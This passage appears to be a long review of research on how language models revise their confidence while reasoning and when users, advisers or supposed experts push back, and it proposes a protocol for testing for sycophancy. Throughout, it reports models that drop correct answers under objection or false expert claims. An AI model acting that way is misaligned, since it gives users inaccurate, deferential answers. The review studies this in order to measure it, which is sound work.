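
- forecasts of events, from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state a view and invite others to argue against it
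- decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper, based on its abstract and reviews

The models reasoned either by chain of thought, working through the question step by step, or by debate, with two copies of the model arguing opposite sides. He and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the question. Some runs had no system prompt, some had a "critical thinking" prompt that told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and some had a "prior-conforming" prompt that told it to argue only for what it already believed. That makes 54 combinations for each way of reasoning.

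A judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the proposition after each step. The scores therefore measure the average change per step.

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive. He and colleagues report average scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. However, the paper review average is 0.086 only if the minus signs on its three negative scores are dropped. With the signs kept, as they are in the table, the average is about 0.057.

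| Questions | Chain-of-thought: average score | Significantly positive | Debate: average score | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 15 of 18 | −0.01 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

These slopes have a small effect in a single step, but the effect can compound. If the line crosses zero at 50%, a slope of 0.10 moves a belief of 60% to about 66% after five steps, and a slope of 0.04 moves it to about 62%.

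The debate results are mixed. None of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 of them were negative. He et al. conclude from a regression on all their data that debate reduces entrenchment. But in paper review, the average debate score was more than twice the average for chain-of-thought.

The system prompts offer a rough check on whether the score measures what it should. It seems to in chain-of-thought forecasting, where it averages about 0.02 under the critical-thinking prompt, 0.03 with no prompt and 0.06 under the prior-conforming prompt. But it doesn't in paper review, where all three negative chain-of-thought scores came from models told to stick to their existing belief, and two of those scores were significantly negative.

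#### The link to accuracy

He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts worse than always answering 50%.

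This supports the idea that the score measures a real fault, since calculating it requires no knowledge of the outcomes. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, which seems too strong. They controlled for the model, prompt, type of question and way of reasoning, but the setups they compared differed in several ways, and something else could have affected both numbers. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so a strongly negative slope counted as much as a strongly positive one.

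They couldn't show the same link in paper review, which they attribute to acceptance decisions being a noisy measure of quality. When two committees independently judged the same submissions to a 2021 conference, their decisions had a correlation of only 0.58. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves forecasting as the only evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy, since opinions on r/ChangeMyView have no correct answers to check against. Forecasting is also where chain-of-thought scores were lowest.

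#### What could explain the positive slopes

Random errors in the judge's readings can't explain them, because noise pushes the slope down. If anything, the true slopes are higher.

Hindsight is a more serious concern. The judge was told to ignore later steps, but it saw all the steps at once, so later ones could still influence the early probabilities it assigned. Suppose a model's belief really stays at 50% for two steps and then jumps to 80% or 20%. A judge that has read the ending might record 50%, 60%, 80% in the first case and 50%, 40%, 20% in the second. The belief before the jump would then seem to predict its direction, and the slope would be positive even if the model reasoned perfectly.

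Agreement between judges doesn't rule out hindsight. Probabilities from three other models and two human raters correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but the human raters did the task the same way as the models, so they could have had the same hindsight. Showing the judge only the text up to each step would solve the problem, but it would require more queries.

The judge was also asked for its own probability as an independent observer, not for the confidence expressed in the text. A model that kept listing arguments for one side might gradually persuade the judge without becoming more confident itself.

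Even if the readings are accurate, a positive slope doesn't show that the reasoning was biased, because the first belief may have been too cautious. If the claims that a model initially rates at 60% are true 70% of the time, good reasoning should raise those beliefs on average. It should also lower the corresponding 40% beliefs in the opposite claims, so the slope would be positive. He et al. found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, which fits this explanation. The slope's link with worse forecasts counts against it, at least for forecasting.

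#### What the results say about current models and sycophancy

Newer models have since replaced all six. DeepSeek R1 was the only one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it was significantly less entrenched than the others. Most leading models now have this training, so the scores may overstate how entrenched current models are.

The reasoning steps also added no evidence beyond the prompt and what the model had already learned. An ideal Bayesian would have worked out the implications immediately, so its confidence would not have changed. A real reasoner will change her mind as she thinks, but she still shouldn't be able to predict the direction. The scores therefore measure how models' confidence changes as they reason, which may differ from how it changes in response to a user or a document. Akke and colleagues gave newer models a stream of experimental results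 and found negative slopes, as a later section describes.

One comparison suggests that the score from solitary reasoning is a poor measure of sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. He and colleagues had already tested that version. With chain-of-thought reasoning and no system prompt, it scored 0.016 on forecasting and 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for the version that replaced it. The wording of the prompts differed somewhat between the two tests, but a fault that users noticed within days barely affected the score. This isn't surprising, since the test included no user for the model to please. He and colleagues suggest extending the method to sycophancy but haven't done so.

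### Tests with no new evidence

Some researchers give the model nothing new to learn, so any systematic shift in its beliefs must be an error. This way, they don't have to decide how far a message should move a belief. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did this by inserting empty exchanges into guessing games. Another approach is to let the model generate the next piece of data itself.

#### Self-generated data

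In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models a list of flips from a possibly biased coin and had them continue it. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and gives heads a probability of 70% on the next one. It generates flip 51, adds it to the list and predicts flip 52. A Bayesian who treated the generated flip as real might go to 70.6% after heads and 68.6% after tails. Heads comes up 70% of the time, so her average prediction is still 70%. If a model went to 72% after heads and stayed at 70% after tails, its average would rise to 71.4%. On average, it would become more confident of heads from flips it generated itself, an error that Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

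They point out that this could matter in practice. A drug company halfway through a clinical trial might use a model to simulate the remaining patients before deciding whether to stop early. If the simulated patients shift the model's prediction on average, the decision depends on a change that no real data supports.

Falck and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. When the models were given 50 flips and generated 25 more, most passed, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. All but GPT-3.5 clearly failed a version with numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

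The failures on longer lists may come from small errors that accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each flip, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the shorter lists when they concluded that the way models learn from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail exact tests of this kind but argue that the failures make predictions only slightly worse. They compared models' predictions of the next item with a Bayesian's using log loss, a penalty that grows as less probability is assigned to what happens. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version.

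Whether an extra loss of 0.020 bits is small depends on the purpose. For a fair coin, a forecaster would incur about that much by predicting 58% instead of 50%. That error hardly matters for guessing the next flip. In a movement test it could matter a great deal, because an error of 8 points in the same direction at every step would be easy to detect and would soon add up. Chlon and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not whether they accumulate, so their result doesn't settle whether beliefs drift.

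#### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test from coin flips to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to write a long list of answers to the same question, one letter per line, as if drawing each letter at random according to its confidence in each option. Before each new letter, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the options. They repeated this many times and averaged the probabilities at each position in the list.

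The model's own random answers contain no information about which option is right, so the average shouldn't change from one position to the next. With Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options each, the average changed a lot over roughly the first five answers and then settled. It also drifted at the start with OLMo 3 7B, and with the larger OLMo 3.1 32B when that model wrote out solutions to maths and science problems.

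Larger models don't seem to avoid this kind of inconsistency automatically. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as its input grew longer. They used questions on which every option was correct, so that a model's skill at finding the right answer couldn't affect the result. Consistency didn't improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematics improved it but also led to more logical failures.

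Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it needs a few answers to reach, but a model could also satisfy the martingale property by copying its earlier answers. Suppose a model ignores the question and gives each option a probability equal to its share of the answers listed so far. If 7 of the first 10 answers are A, it gives A a probability of 7/10. After the next answer, that becomes 8/11 with probability 7/10 or 7/11 with probability 3/10, so its expected value is still 7/10, as the martingale property requires. The prompt told the models not to rely on their earlier answers, but they may have done so anyway.

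The accuracy figures also make it hard to treat the settled probabilities as a true belief. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used the most common answer in the long lists as its answer. Either the drift or the unusual prompt had caused it to miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

#### Reducing the drift

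Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. In "answer seeding", they asked the question several times in the normal way and put those answers at the start of the list. This reduced the early drift and restored the lost accuracy. They also fine-tuned the models to make the probabilities at early positions match those at later ones. Fine-tuning reduced the drift further, including on two sets of questions they hadn't used for training.

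The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with calibration error in percentage points.

| Method | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AI2-ARC: accuracy | Calibration error | TinyMMLU: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78.0% | 10.7 | 80.5% | 12.5 | 61.2% | 24.6 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0% | 12.7 | 62.6% | 16.2 | 46.0% | 17.6 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0% | 19.7 | 80.7% | 12.6 | 61.2% | 12.8 |
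| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 6.7 | 80.5% | 8.5 | 62.2% | 15.7 |

Fine-tuning with five seeds gave better calibration than a direct question on all three sets, with almost no change in accuracy. With only one seed, though, the fine-tuned model's calibration error on AI2-ARC was 19.4 points, compared with 12.5 for a direct question. On CommonsenseQA, seeding without fine-tuning reduced drift but raised the calibration error from 12.7 to 19.7 points.

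Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. The fine-tuning also teaches a model to be consistent only with its own answers, so a model could learn this perfectly and still abandon its answer as soon as a user objects.

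## Designing a fair test of user pushback

The movement test is fair only if messages arrive about as often as a well-informed reasoner would expect. In most sycophancy tests, the user objects every time. In SycEval, as *FIGS* (2026) describes it, the model answers a question and a challenger then rebuts the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept sending the model persuasive messages until it changed its answer. In one test in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a user repeatedly challenges the model in support of an incorrect view.

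These designs show how easily a model yields to pushback, but they invalidate the movement test. When a user objects to right and wrong answers alike, the objections provide no evidence about whether an answer is right, but the model has no information that distinguishes this user from an ordinary one. If it responds in a way that would be sensible with an ordinary user, the test counts the response as a fault.

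### A worked example

This example uses figures calculated from Bayes' rule and the formula for excess movement, not measurements of a real model. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each answer it gives and is right 80% of the time. A simulated user objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, and otherwise replies "OK, thanks."

The user objects in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 36%, of conversations. In 24% of all conversations, the user objects to a correct answer, so after an objection a Bayesian's confidence that the answer is correct is 0.24/0.36, or 0.667. Without an objection, it is 0.56/0.64, or 0.875.

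| What the user does | Probability | Belief afterwards | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.36 | 0.667 | 0.018 | −0.062 | 0.080 |
| Doesn't object | 0.64 | 0.875 | 0.006 | 0.051 | −0.045 |
| Average | | 0.800 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

Suppose a model caves, lowering its belief to 0.4 after an objection, but otherwise behaves like the Bayesian. Its excess movement after an objection is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its average excess movement is 0.36 × 0.24 − 0.64 × 0.045 ≈ 0.058.

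### What happens when the user always objects

If the user objects every time, the Bayesian's belief falls to 0.667 in every conversation, and its average excess movement is 0.080. That is higher than the caving model's 0.058 in the fair test, so a researcher who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the Bayesian was more sycophantic.

The scripted test would still rank the two models correctly, because the caving model would score 0.24, but a rational model would no longer score zero. A model that ignored the user completely would score zero, and one that gave objections half their proper weight would lower its belief only to 0.739 and score 0.037. Both would score better than the Bayesian model, so the scripted test favors models that update too little.

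Adding the correct answer to the end of the stream doesn't solve this. The scripted objections carry no information, so the answer is still right 80% of the time, and learning the truth raises the Bayesian's belief from 0.667 to 0.8 on average. This last update contributes −0.044 to the excess, leaving a total of 0.036 instead of zero.

The problem is even greater when the user only defends wrong answers. In their main experiments, Shapira and colleagues kept the questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. This suited their purpose of comparing the influence of different sources. But a Bayesian who knew the design would become certain of their original answer as soon as anyone disagreed.

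### Why selecting the objections doesn't help

Analysing only the turns where the user objected biases the result, even in a fair test or in conversations with real users. In the example, it brings back the false excess of 0.080. Analysing only the other turns gives an excess of −0.045, which makes the Bayesian look entrenched.

Expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction given everything known before a message arrives, but not once the message is known. Augenblick and Rabin followed the same principle when choosing which outcome of a sporting event to track on Betfair. They chose the outcome whose first traded odds were closest to even, rather than the one with the most trading, because heavy trading might be correlated with large price movements.

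Sorting pushback trials by whether the model's initial answer was correct biases the test, even though the researcher knows from the start which answers are right, because the model doesn't. When the answer is right, the user objects only 30% of the time, so the Bayesian's average excess movement is 0.3 × 0.080 − 0.7 × 0.045, or −0.0075. When the answer is wrong, the average is +0.030. Many studies keep only initially correct answers, which would make a Bayesian appear to underreact.

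Researchers can safely sort conversations by information the model already has, such as the topic or the turn number. They can compare bare objections with reasoned ones by assigning each conversation a type of user in advance and keeping all the conversations of each type, including those without an objection. If the types object at different rates, the model should be told which type it is talking to. Stopping when the model changes its answer, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did, is also harmless in itself, because the decision depends only on what has already happened.

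### A usable protocol

The following procedure avoids these problems:

1. Choose questions with known answers, on which the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy and isn't close to 50%.
2. Let the model answer, and track the proposition "this first answer is correct" from then on.
3. Read the model's confidence in a side branch.
4. Check the answer, then decide by random draw whether the user objects, using one rate for right answers and a higher one for wrong answers.
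5. Send either an objection or a neutral reply, and record both as messages.
6. Read the confidence again in a new side branch, with the same wording.
7. Add the truth to the end of the stream, as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
8. Average excess movement over all the conversations, and cluster the standard errors by conversation.

#### Deciding when the user objects

Letting a second language model play the user would be easier, but that model would then determine the objection rates. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the cases below, the assistant had disagreed with something the user believed.

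| Who replied | Objected when the assistant was right | Objected when it was wrong | A Bayesian's belief after an objection, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 19% | 24% | 76% |
| Simulated users (GPT-6 Luna) | 21% | 49% | 63% |

The last column follows from Huang's rates. An objection from the simulated user is much stronger evidence of an error than one from a real user, because the simulator tends to object when it judges the assistant wrong. A model that had learned how real users behave would underreact to it. The comparison is rough, since Huang didn't plan it in advance and relied on an AI judge to decide who was right. But it is a good reason to set the rates by random draw and check that the actual rates match.

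The wording of the objections should come from a fixed template, because objections written by a language model could hint at the right answer. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this by using a writer that was not given the question. They also found that small differences in a template can have large effects. Naming a rival answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. Moving the reply-format instruction from the objection to the original question made one model give in to the user more often and another less often.

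Naming an answer also changes the evidence. If the user names the right answer whenever the model is wrong, her message gives information about each option, and the two objection rates no longer describe it fully. Questions with only two options avoid this problem. Formatting instructions can go in the side branch, where the user's message can't affect their position.

#### Telling the model the rates

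The caving model's drop to 0.4 would be correct if users objected to 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. If the model isn't given these rates, its excess movement could come from estimating them badly instead of from a tendency to defer to users.

Telling the model the rates removes this ambiguity. The prompt could state that this user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Studies more often give a single accuracy figure. For example, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) includes prompts saying that a source's earlier reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time.

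The prompt needs to give more than the simulated user's overall accuracy. If we count a neutral reply as agreement, she is right in 68% of conversations. A model given only this figure might reasonably treat her as equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Its confidence would then fall to 0.653 after an objection and rise to 0.895 otherwise, for an average excess of about −0.005. The model would seem to underreact only because the prompt was misleading.

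Models differ in how well they use information about a source's accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found that models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested two much smaller models on four-option questions. Raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise a Bayesian's response by 5.89 on the log-odds scale, but it raised Qwen 3.5 2B's response by 1.46 and Gemma 4 E2B's by 0.40. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when told that the predictor was never right.

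But real users don't announce their error rates, so withholding them is more realistic. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a simulated reporter that tells the truth 80% of the time, without giving the model that figure. Running both versions seems best. If the excess disappears when the model is given the rates, the model probably weighs objections properly but misjudges how often users make them.

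A researcher can also check whether the model's update matches its own probability estimates. Atwell and colleagues had models estimate how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. A pushback study could do the same in a side branch, asking the model how likely this user is to object if the answer is right and how likely if it is wrong. If the model estimated 10% and 60%, its drop to 0.4 would be consistent with those estimates.

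#### Recording the absence of an objection

If the user writes nothing, the conversation text doesn't change, so a language model has no reason to become more confident. In the example, a model whose confidence correctly falls to 0.667 after an objection but stays at 0.8 otherwise has an average excess of 0.029. This is half the caving model's figure, and it arises entirely because there is no message when the user doesn't object.

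The neutral reply should sound natural without adding anything about the answer. "OK, thanks" is simple but not very typical. Huang classified only about 2% of real replies as acknowledgements when the assistant had disagreed with the user, and about 6% when it had agreed. A follow-up request that takes no position on the answer might be more realistic.

#### Adding the truth

The final step, from the model's last belief to the truth, helps distinguish caving from overconfidence. A model could weigh objections perfectly and still be 95% sure of answers that are right only 80% of the time.

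| Model | Average excess after the user's reply | Average excess when the truth is added |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 80% sure | 0 | 0 |
| Caving, 80% sure | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Correct weighting, but 95% sure | 0.003 | 0.127 |

The overconfident model almost passes the test when the user replies but fails badly when the truth is revealed. Augenblick and Rabin similarly note that someone who updates correctly, but on different information from what the researcher has in mind, can pass the test until the researcher includes the actual outcome.

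It is best to report the two steps separately. Whether an answer is right is largely a matter of chance given the model's information, which adds a lot of variation that can hide a small error in how the model responds to the user. Adding the correct answer to the test also doesn't expose a model that ignores every message, because its unchanged confidence of 80% matches its accuracy.

#### Counting independent observations

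A conversation with one user reply provides one observation of the model's response. Longer conversations provide several, but these may not be independent, so the standard errors should be clustered by conversation. The researcher also has to decide whether a second objection adds new information. If the user makes a fresh random draw each time, a second objection should lower the Bayesian's belief from 67% to 50%. If she is only repeating herself, the belief should stay at 67%.

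Reusing questions creates a similar problem, because if the model's answer to a question is wrong, every conversation about that question has the higher objection rate. In the example, 1,000 conversations spread over 50 questions would be about as informative as 460 on separate questions, so standard errors should be clustered by question too.

### How many conversations to run

A common target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fault that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent observations needed is about

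n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of excess movement / average excess movement)².

The caving model has an average excess of 0.058 and a standard deviation of 0.137, so about 45 turns are enough.

Underreaction is harder to detect. Suppose a model gives both objections and non-objections half their proper weight (β = ½). Its belief falls to 0.739 after an objection and rises to 0.841 without one, and its average excess is only −0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Detecting this takes about 1,050 turns because the model's changes in belief would average zero if users objected in 40% of conversations, which is close to the actual 36%.

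The rule of thumb that total movement should be at least 3 also applies. The Bayesian moves 0.010 per turn, so it needs about 300 turns to reach 3. The caving model needs about 50, slightly more than the power calculation gives, and the half-weight model needs about 1,240. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of model she has, so 300 turns seems a sensible minimum. With that many, she would almost certainly detect the caving model but would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the half-weight model.

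The simulated user's objection rates greatly affect how much data it takes to detect underreaction. In each row of this table, the model starts 80% sure, is right 80% of the time and gives every message half its proper weight.

| User objects to right answers | User objects to wrong answers | Bayesian's belief after an objection | Turns needed to detect half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | about 190 |
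| 30% | 60% | 67% | about 1,050 |
| 19% | 24% | 76% | about 32,000 |

The last row uses Huang's rates for real users. These users' objections are such weak evidence that halving their weight hardly changes the model's beliefs, so it makes sense to test for stubbornness with a better-informed user. The first row also shows why a drop in confidence can't be judged without knowing the user's rates. With that user, a drop to 0.4 after an objection would be slightly too small.

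These figures assume confidence is measured exactly. If it is instead estimated as a share of 20 samples, noise adds a false excess more than six times the size of the half-weight effect, in the opposite direction. A test for underreaction therefore needs one of the noise corrections described earlier.

#### Sending both replies

A researcher can copy a conversation with a language model, send the objection to one copy and the neutral reply to the other, and weight the two results by the rates she would have used in the random draw. In the example, the objection gets a weight of 0.3 and the neutral reply 0.7 if the answer is right. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4 if the answer is wrong.

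A Bayesian's weighted excess still averages zero across questions, but the randomness of the draw no longer adds variation. By the same power calculation, detecting the half-weight model would take about 66 questions instead of 1,050. Only about 13 of the 66 would have wrong answers, too few to rely on, so a few hundred questions would be safer. Real questions also vary more than the identical ones in the example, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

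The same method could make existing scripted tests usable. If a benchmark already sends an objection to every answer, right or wrong, its designers could add a copy of each conversation with a neutral reply instead, measure confidence before and after each reply, and apply the weights. When the model doesn't know the rates, the designers could try different weights on the same data to see which kinds of user would make its responses reasonable.

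## What models do when users push back

Only a few studies of pushback record a model's confidence both before and after the challenge, and none of those described here ran a movement test. Most show how far models move when someone disagrees, but not whether a Bayesian would have moved as far. Some of the data could be reused for a movement test, and the most suitable data come from Google DeepMind and University College London.

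### Advice of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and measured their confidence from token probabilities. A second prompt then introduced another language model as an adviser, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The researchers showed the model its first answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest. Because the adviser was fictitious, they could put each of 2,000 questions to Google's Gemma 3 12B in all 36 combinations of accuracy, advice and visibility.

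When a question has two options and the adviser's accuracy is stated, Bayes' rule implies that a model should switch to a disagreeing adviser's answer whenever its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time, in trials where it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
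|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave up answers it had rated at, say, 70% when an adviser who was right half the time disagreed. Such an adviser provides no evidence, and Gemma had been told that 50% was chance. Disagreement from a 60% accurate adviser should divide the odds that Gemma's answer is right by 1.5, but Gemma behaved as if the disagreement divided them by more than 11.

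Models overreacted to disagreement much more than to agreement. Gemma 3 12B's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as a Bayesian's would have after disagreement, but only 1.10 times as much after agreement. The figures were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues calculated these ratios trial by trial, so trials in which a Bayesian's confidence would hardly have changed may have too much influence on the figures.

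They argue that this isn't simple sycophancy, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well. The adviser was another language model, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond when a user makes the same objection.

### The effect of seeing the first answer

The next table avoids the problem with ratios by using differences. It shows how many percentage points the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below a Bayesian's, averaged over all levels of accuracy.

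| Model | First answer | Adviser agrees | Adviser disagrees | Adviser gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Hidden | +5 | −30 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Visible | +9 | +9 | +21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hidden | +3 | −34 | −8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Visible | +7 | +1 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | Hidden | −2 | −31 | −15 |
| GPT-4o | Visible | +5 | −25 | +14 |

Seeing their own answers made all three models overconfident when the adviser gave no answer, even though those answers gave them no new information about latitude. In the Gemma models, this added confidence hid their overreaction to disagreement. Gemma 3 27B's confidence ended up almost exactly where a Bayesian's would, but only because two large errors cancelled out. GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low.

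About half of GPT-4o's 31-point confidence shortfall after disagreement may have nothing to do with the adviser, because its confidence was already 15 points too low when its answer was hidden and it received no advice.

The boost seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer about equally often when it was visible (33%) and when it was hidden (31%). Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with wrong ones in an easy task about which of two numbers was even, the model changed 75% of the wrong answers.

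These data could support a movement test because confidence always refers to the first answer and every question has both an agreeing and a disagreeing version. An analyst would only need to weight the two versions by how often an adviser of the stated accuracy would agree or disagree.

The table allows a rough calculation. A model that is 80% confident should expect an adviser who is right 75% of the time to disagree in 35% of cases. Applying that rate to the gaps in the table gives these average values of excess movement:

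| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The gaps combine different accuracies and levels of confidence, so their signs are more reliable than their sizes. All three models overreact when they can't see their first answer, but the Gemma models look entrenched when they can see it.

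The negative values depend on when the first reading is taken. Kumaran and colleagues measured initial confidence before the answer was visible, so the boost counts as part of the change. If a researcher takes the first reading after the model has answered, as in the protocol described earlier, that reading includes the boost. The test then measures only the response to the adviser, and the overreaction reappears. Even with its answer visible, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after disagreement by twice as much as a Bayesian would, once the researchers had subtracted the boost. The test would detect the inflated first reading only if the researcher added the truth to the end of the stream.

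### False claims of expertise

Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, in *PARROT*, also measured confidence in fixed answers. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a confident claim by a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. They obtained probabilities for 16 of the models, and the table shows six of those 16.

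| Model | Chose the expert's answer | Change in probability of the right answer | Change in probability of the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% | −33 points | +65 points |
| GPT-4 | 80% | −51 points | +69 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44% | −17 points | +31 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | −12 points | +12 points |
| GPT-4o | 16% | −5 points | +6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | −1 point | +2 points |

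GPT-5 chose the expert's answer only 4% of the time. Newer models have replaced even GPT-5, so the models with the largest shifts in the table are now several generations old.

These averages set a lower limit on movement, because the average of a squared change can't be smaller than the square of the average change. For GPT-4, movement must have averaged at least 0.51² + 0.69², or about 0.73, over those two options alone. For GPT-4.1, the lower limit is close to zero. Large rises and falls could have cancelled out in its averages, but not for the expert's answer, whose probability never rose by more than 21 points on any question.

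A movement of 0.73 is very large, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 overreacted. Experienced physicians are usually right when they are confident about a medical question, so a Bayesian who trusted one would sometimes move far toward a wrong answer. In *PARROT* the expert is always wrong, so a movement test would also need a version of each question in which the expert names the right answer, and an assumption about how often such experts are right.

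### Reversals that reported confidence doesn't show

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten hosted models on questions about computer-generated images. In one experiment, each model answered a question and gave its confidence, saw answers attributed to three peers, then answered and gave its confidence again. In some trials the peers' answers came from real models, while in others the researchers attributed the same answer to all three peers, always one that contradicted the model's own.

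Answers changed a lot, but average reported confidence never moved by more than 0.079. When the three peers contradicted GPT-5.6 Luna, it abandoned 66% of its right answers, compared with 5% when it saw no peers. Its average confidence rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

The reported confidence stayed steady because it referred to a different answer after each switch. If Luna was as confident as usual when it switched, its belief in the original answer fell from 92% to 5% or less, and its belief movement averaged at least 0.5 on the questions it first answered correctly. The expected movement for a Bayesian who is 92% confident is at most 0.07.

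Even so, this comparison can't establish overreaction, because the unanimous peers contradicted every answer, right or wrong. The trials with real peers would suit a movement test better if the researchers didn't select peers for disagreeing, because real peers are more likely to disagree with a wrong answer than with a right one. Models also responded more sensibly to real peers. Compared with a control in which they saw no peers, all ten corrected significantly more of their wrong answers, and five showed no clear increase in abandoning right ones. But a movement test would still need the models' confidence in their first answer before and after they saw the peers' answers.

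#### Measures that move in different directions

Measures of confidence can also give conflicting results for the same conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5 7B, then replayed each first answer several times, each time with a different user reply. The table shows the average change in three measures: the confidence the model stated, the average probability of the words in its answer, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

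| User's reply | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is correct | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Disagrees and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Disagrees and names the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user said that the answer was correct. Tran attributes the decline to the number of turns rather than to what the user says, and found it consistently only in Qwen2.5 7B. The decline would distort a movement test because the model's stated confidence averaged only 28% to begin with, and a fall from there counts as a move towards certainty. The test could therefore show entrenchment in a model that was only giving lower numbers with every turn.

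The probability of "true" looks more useful, because it hardly changed after uninformative replies and fell by 0.85 when the user talked the model out of a right answer. But its average can hide changes in opposite directions. When the user named the right answer, the average change was zero, although the probability rose by 0.15 where the model corrected itself and fell by 0.41 where Tran's automatic scoring recorded a right answer turning wrong. Most of those apparent losses were scoring errors.

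All three measures refer to whatever answer the model gives at that turn, so Tran's data can't support a movement test as they stand. The design could support one if the experimenter kept asking about the first answer, because it sends agreement and disagreement to copies of the same conversation.

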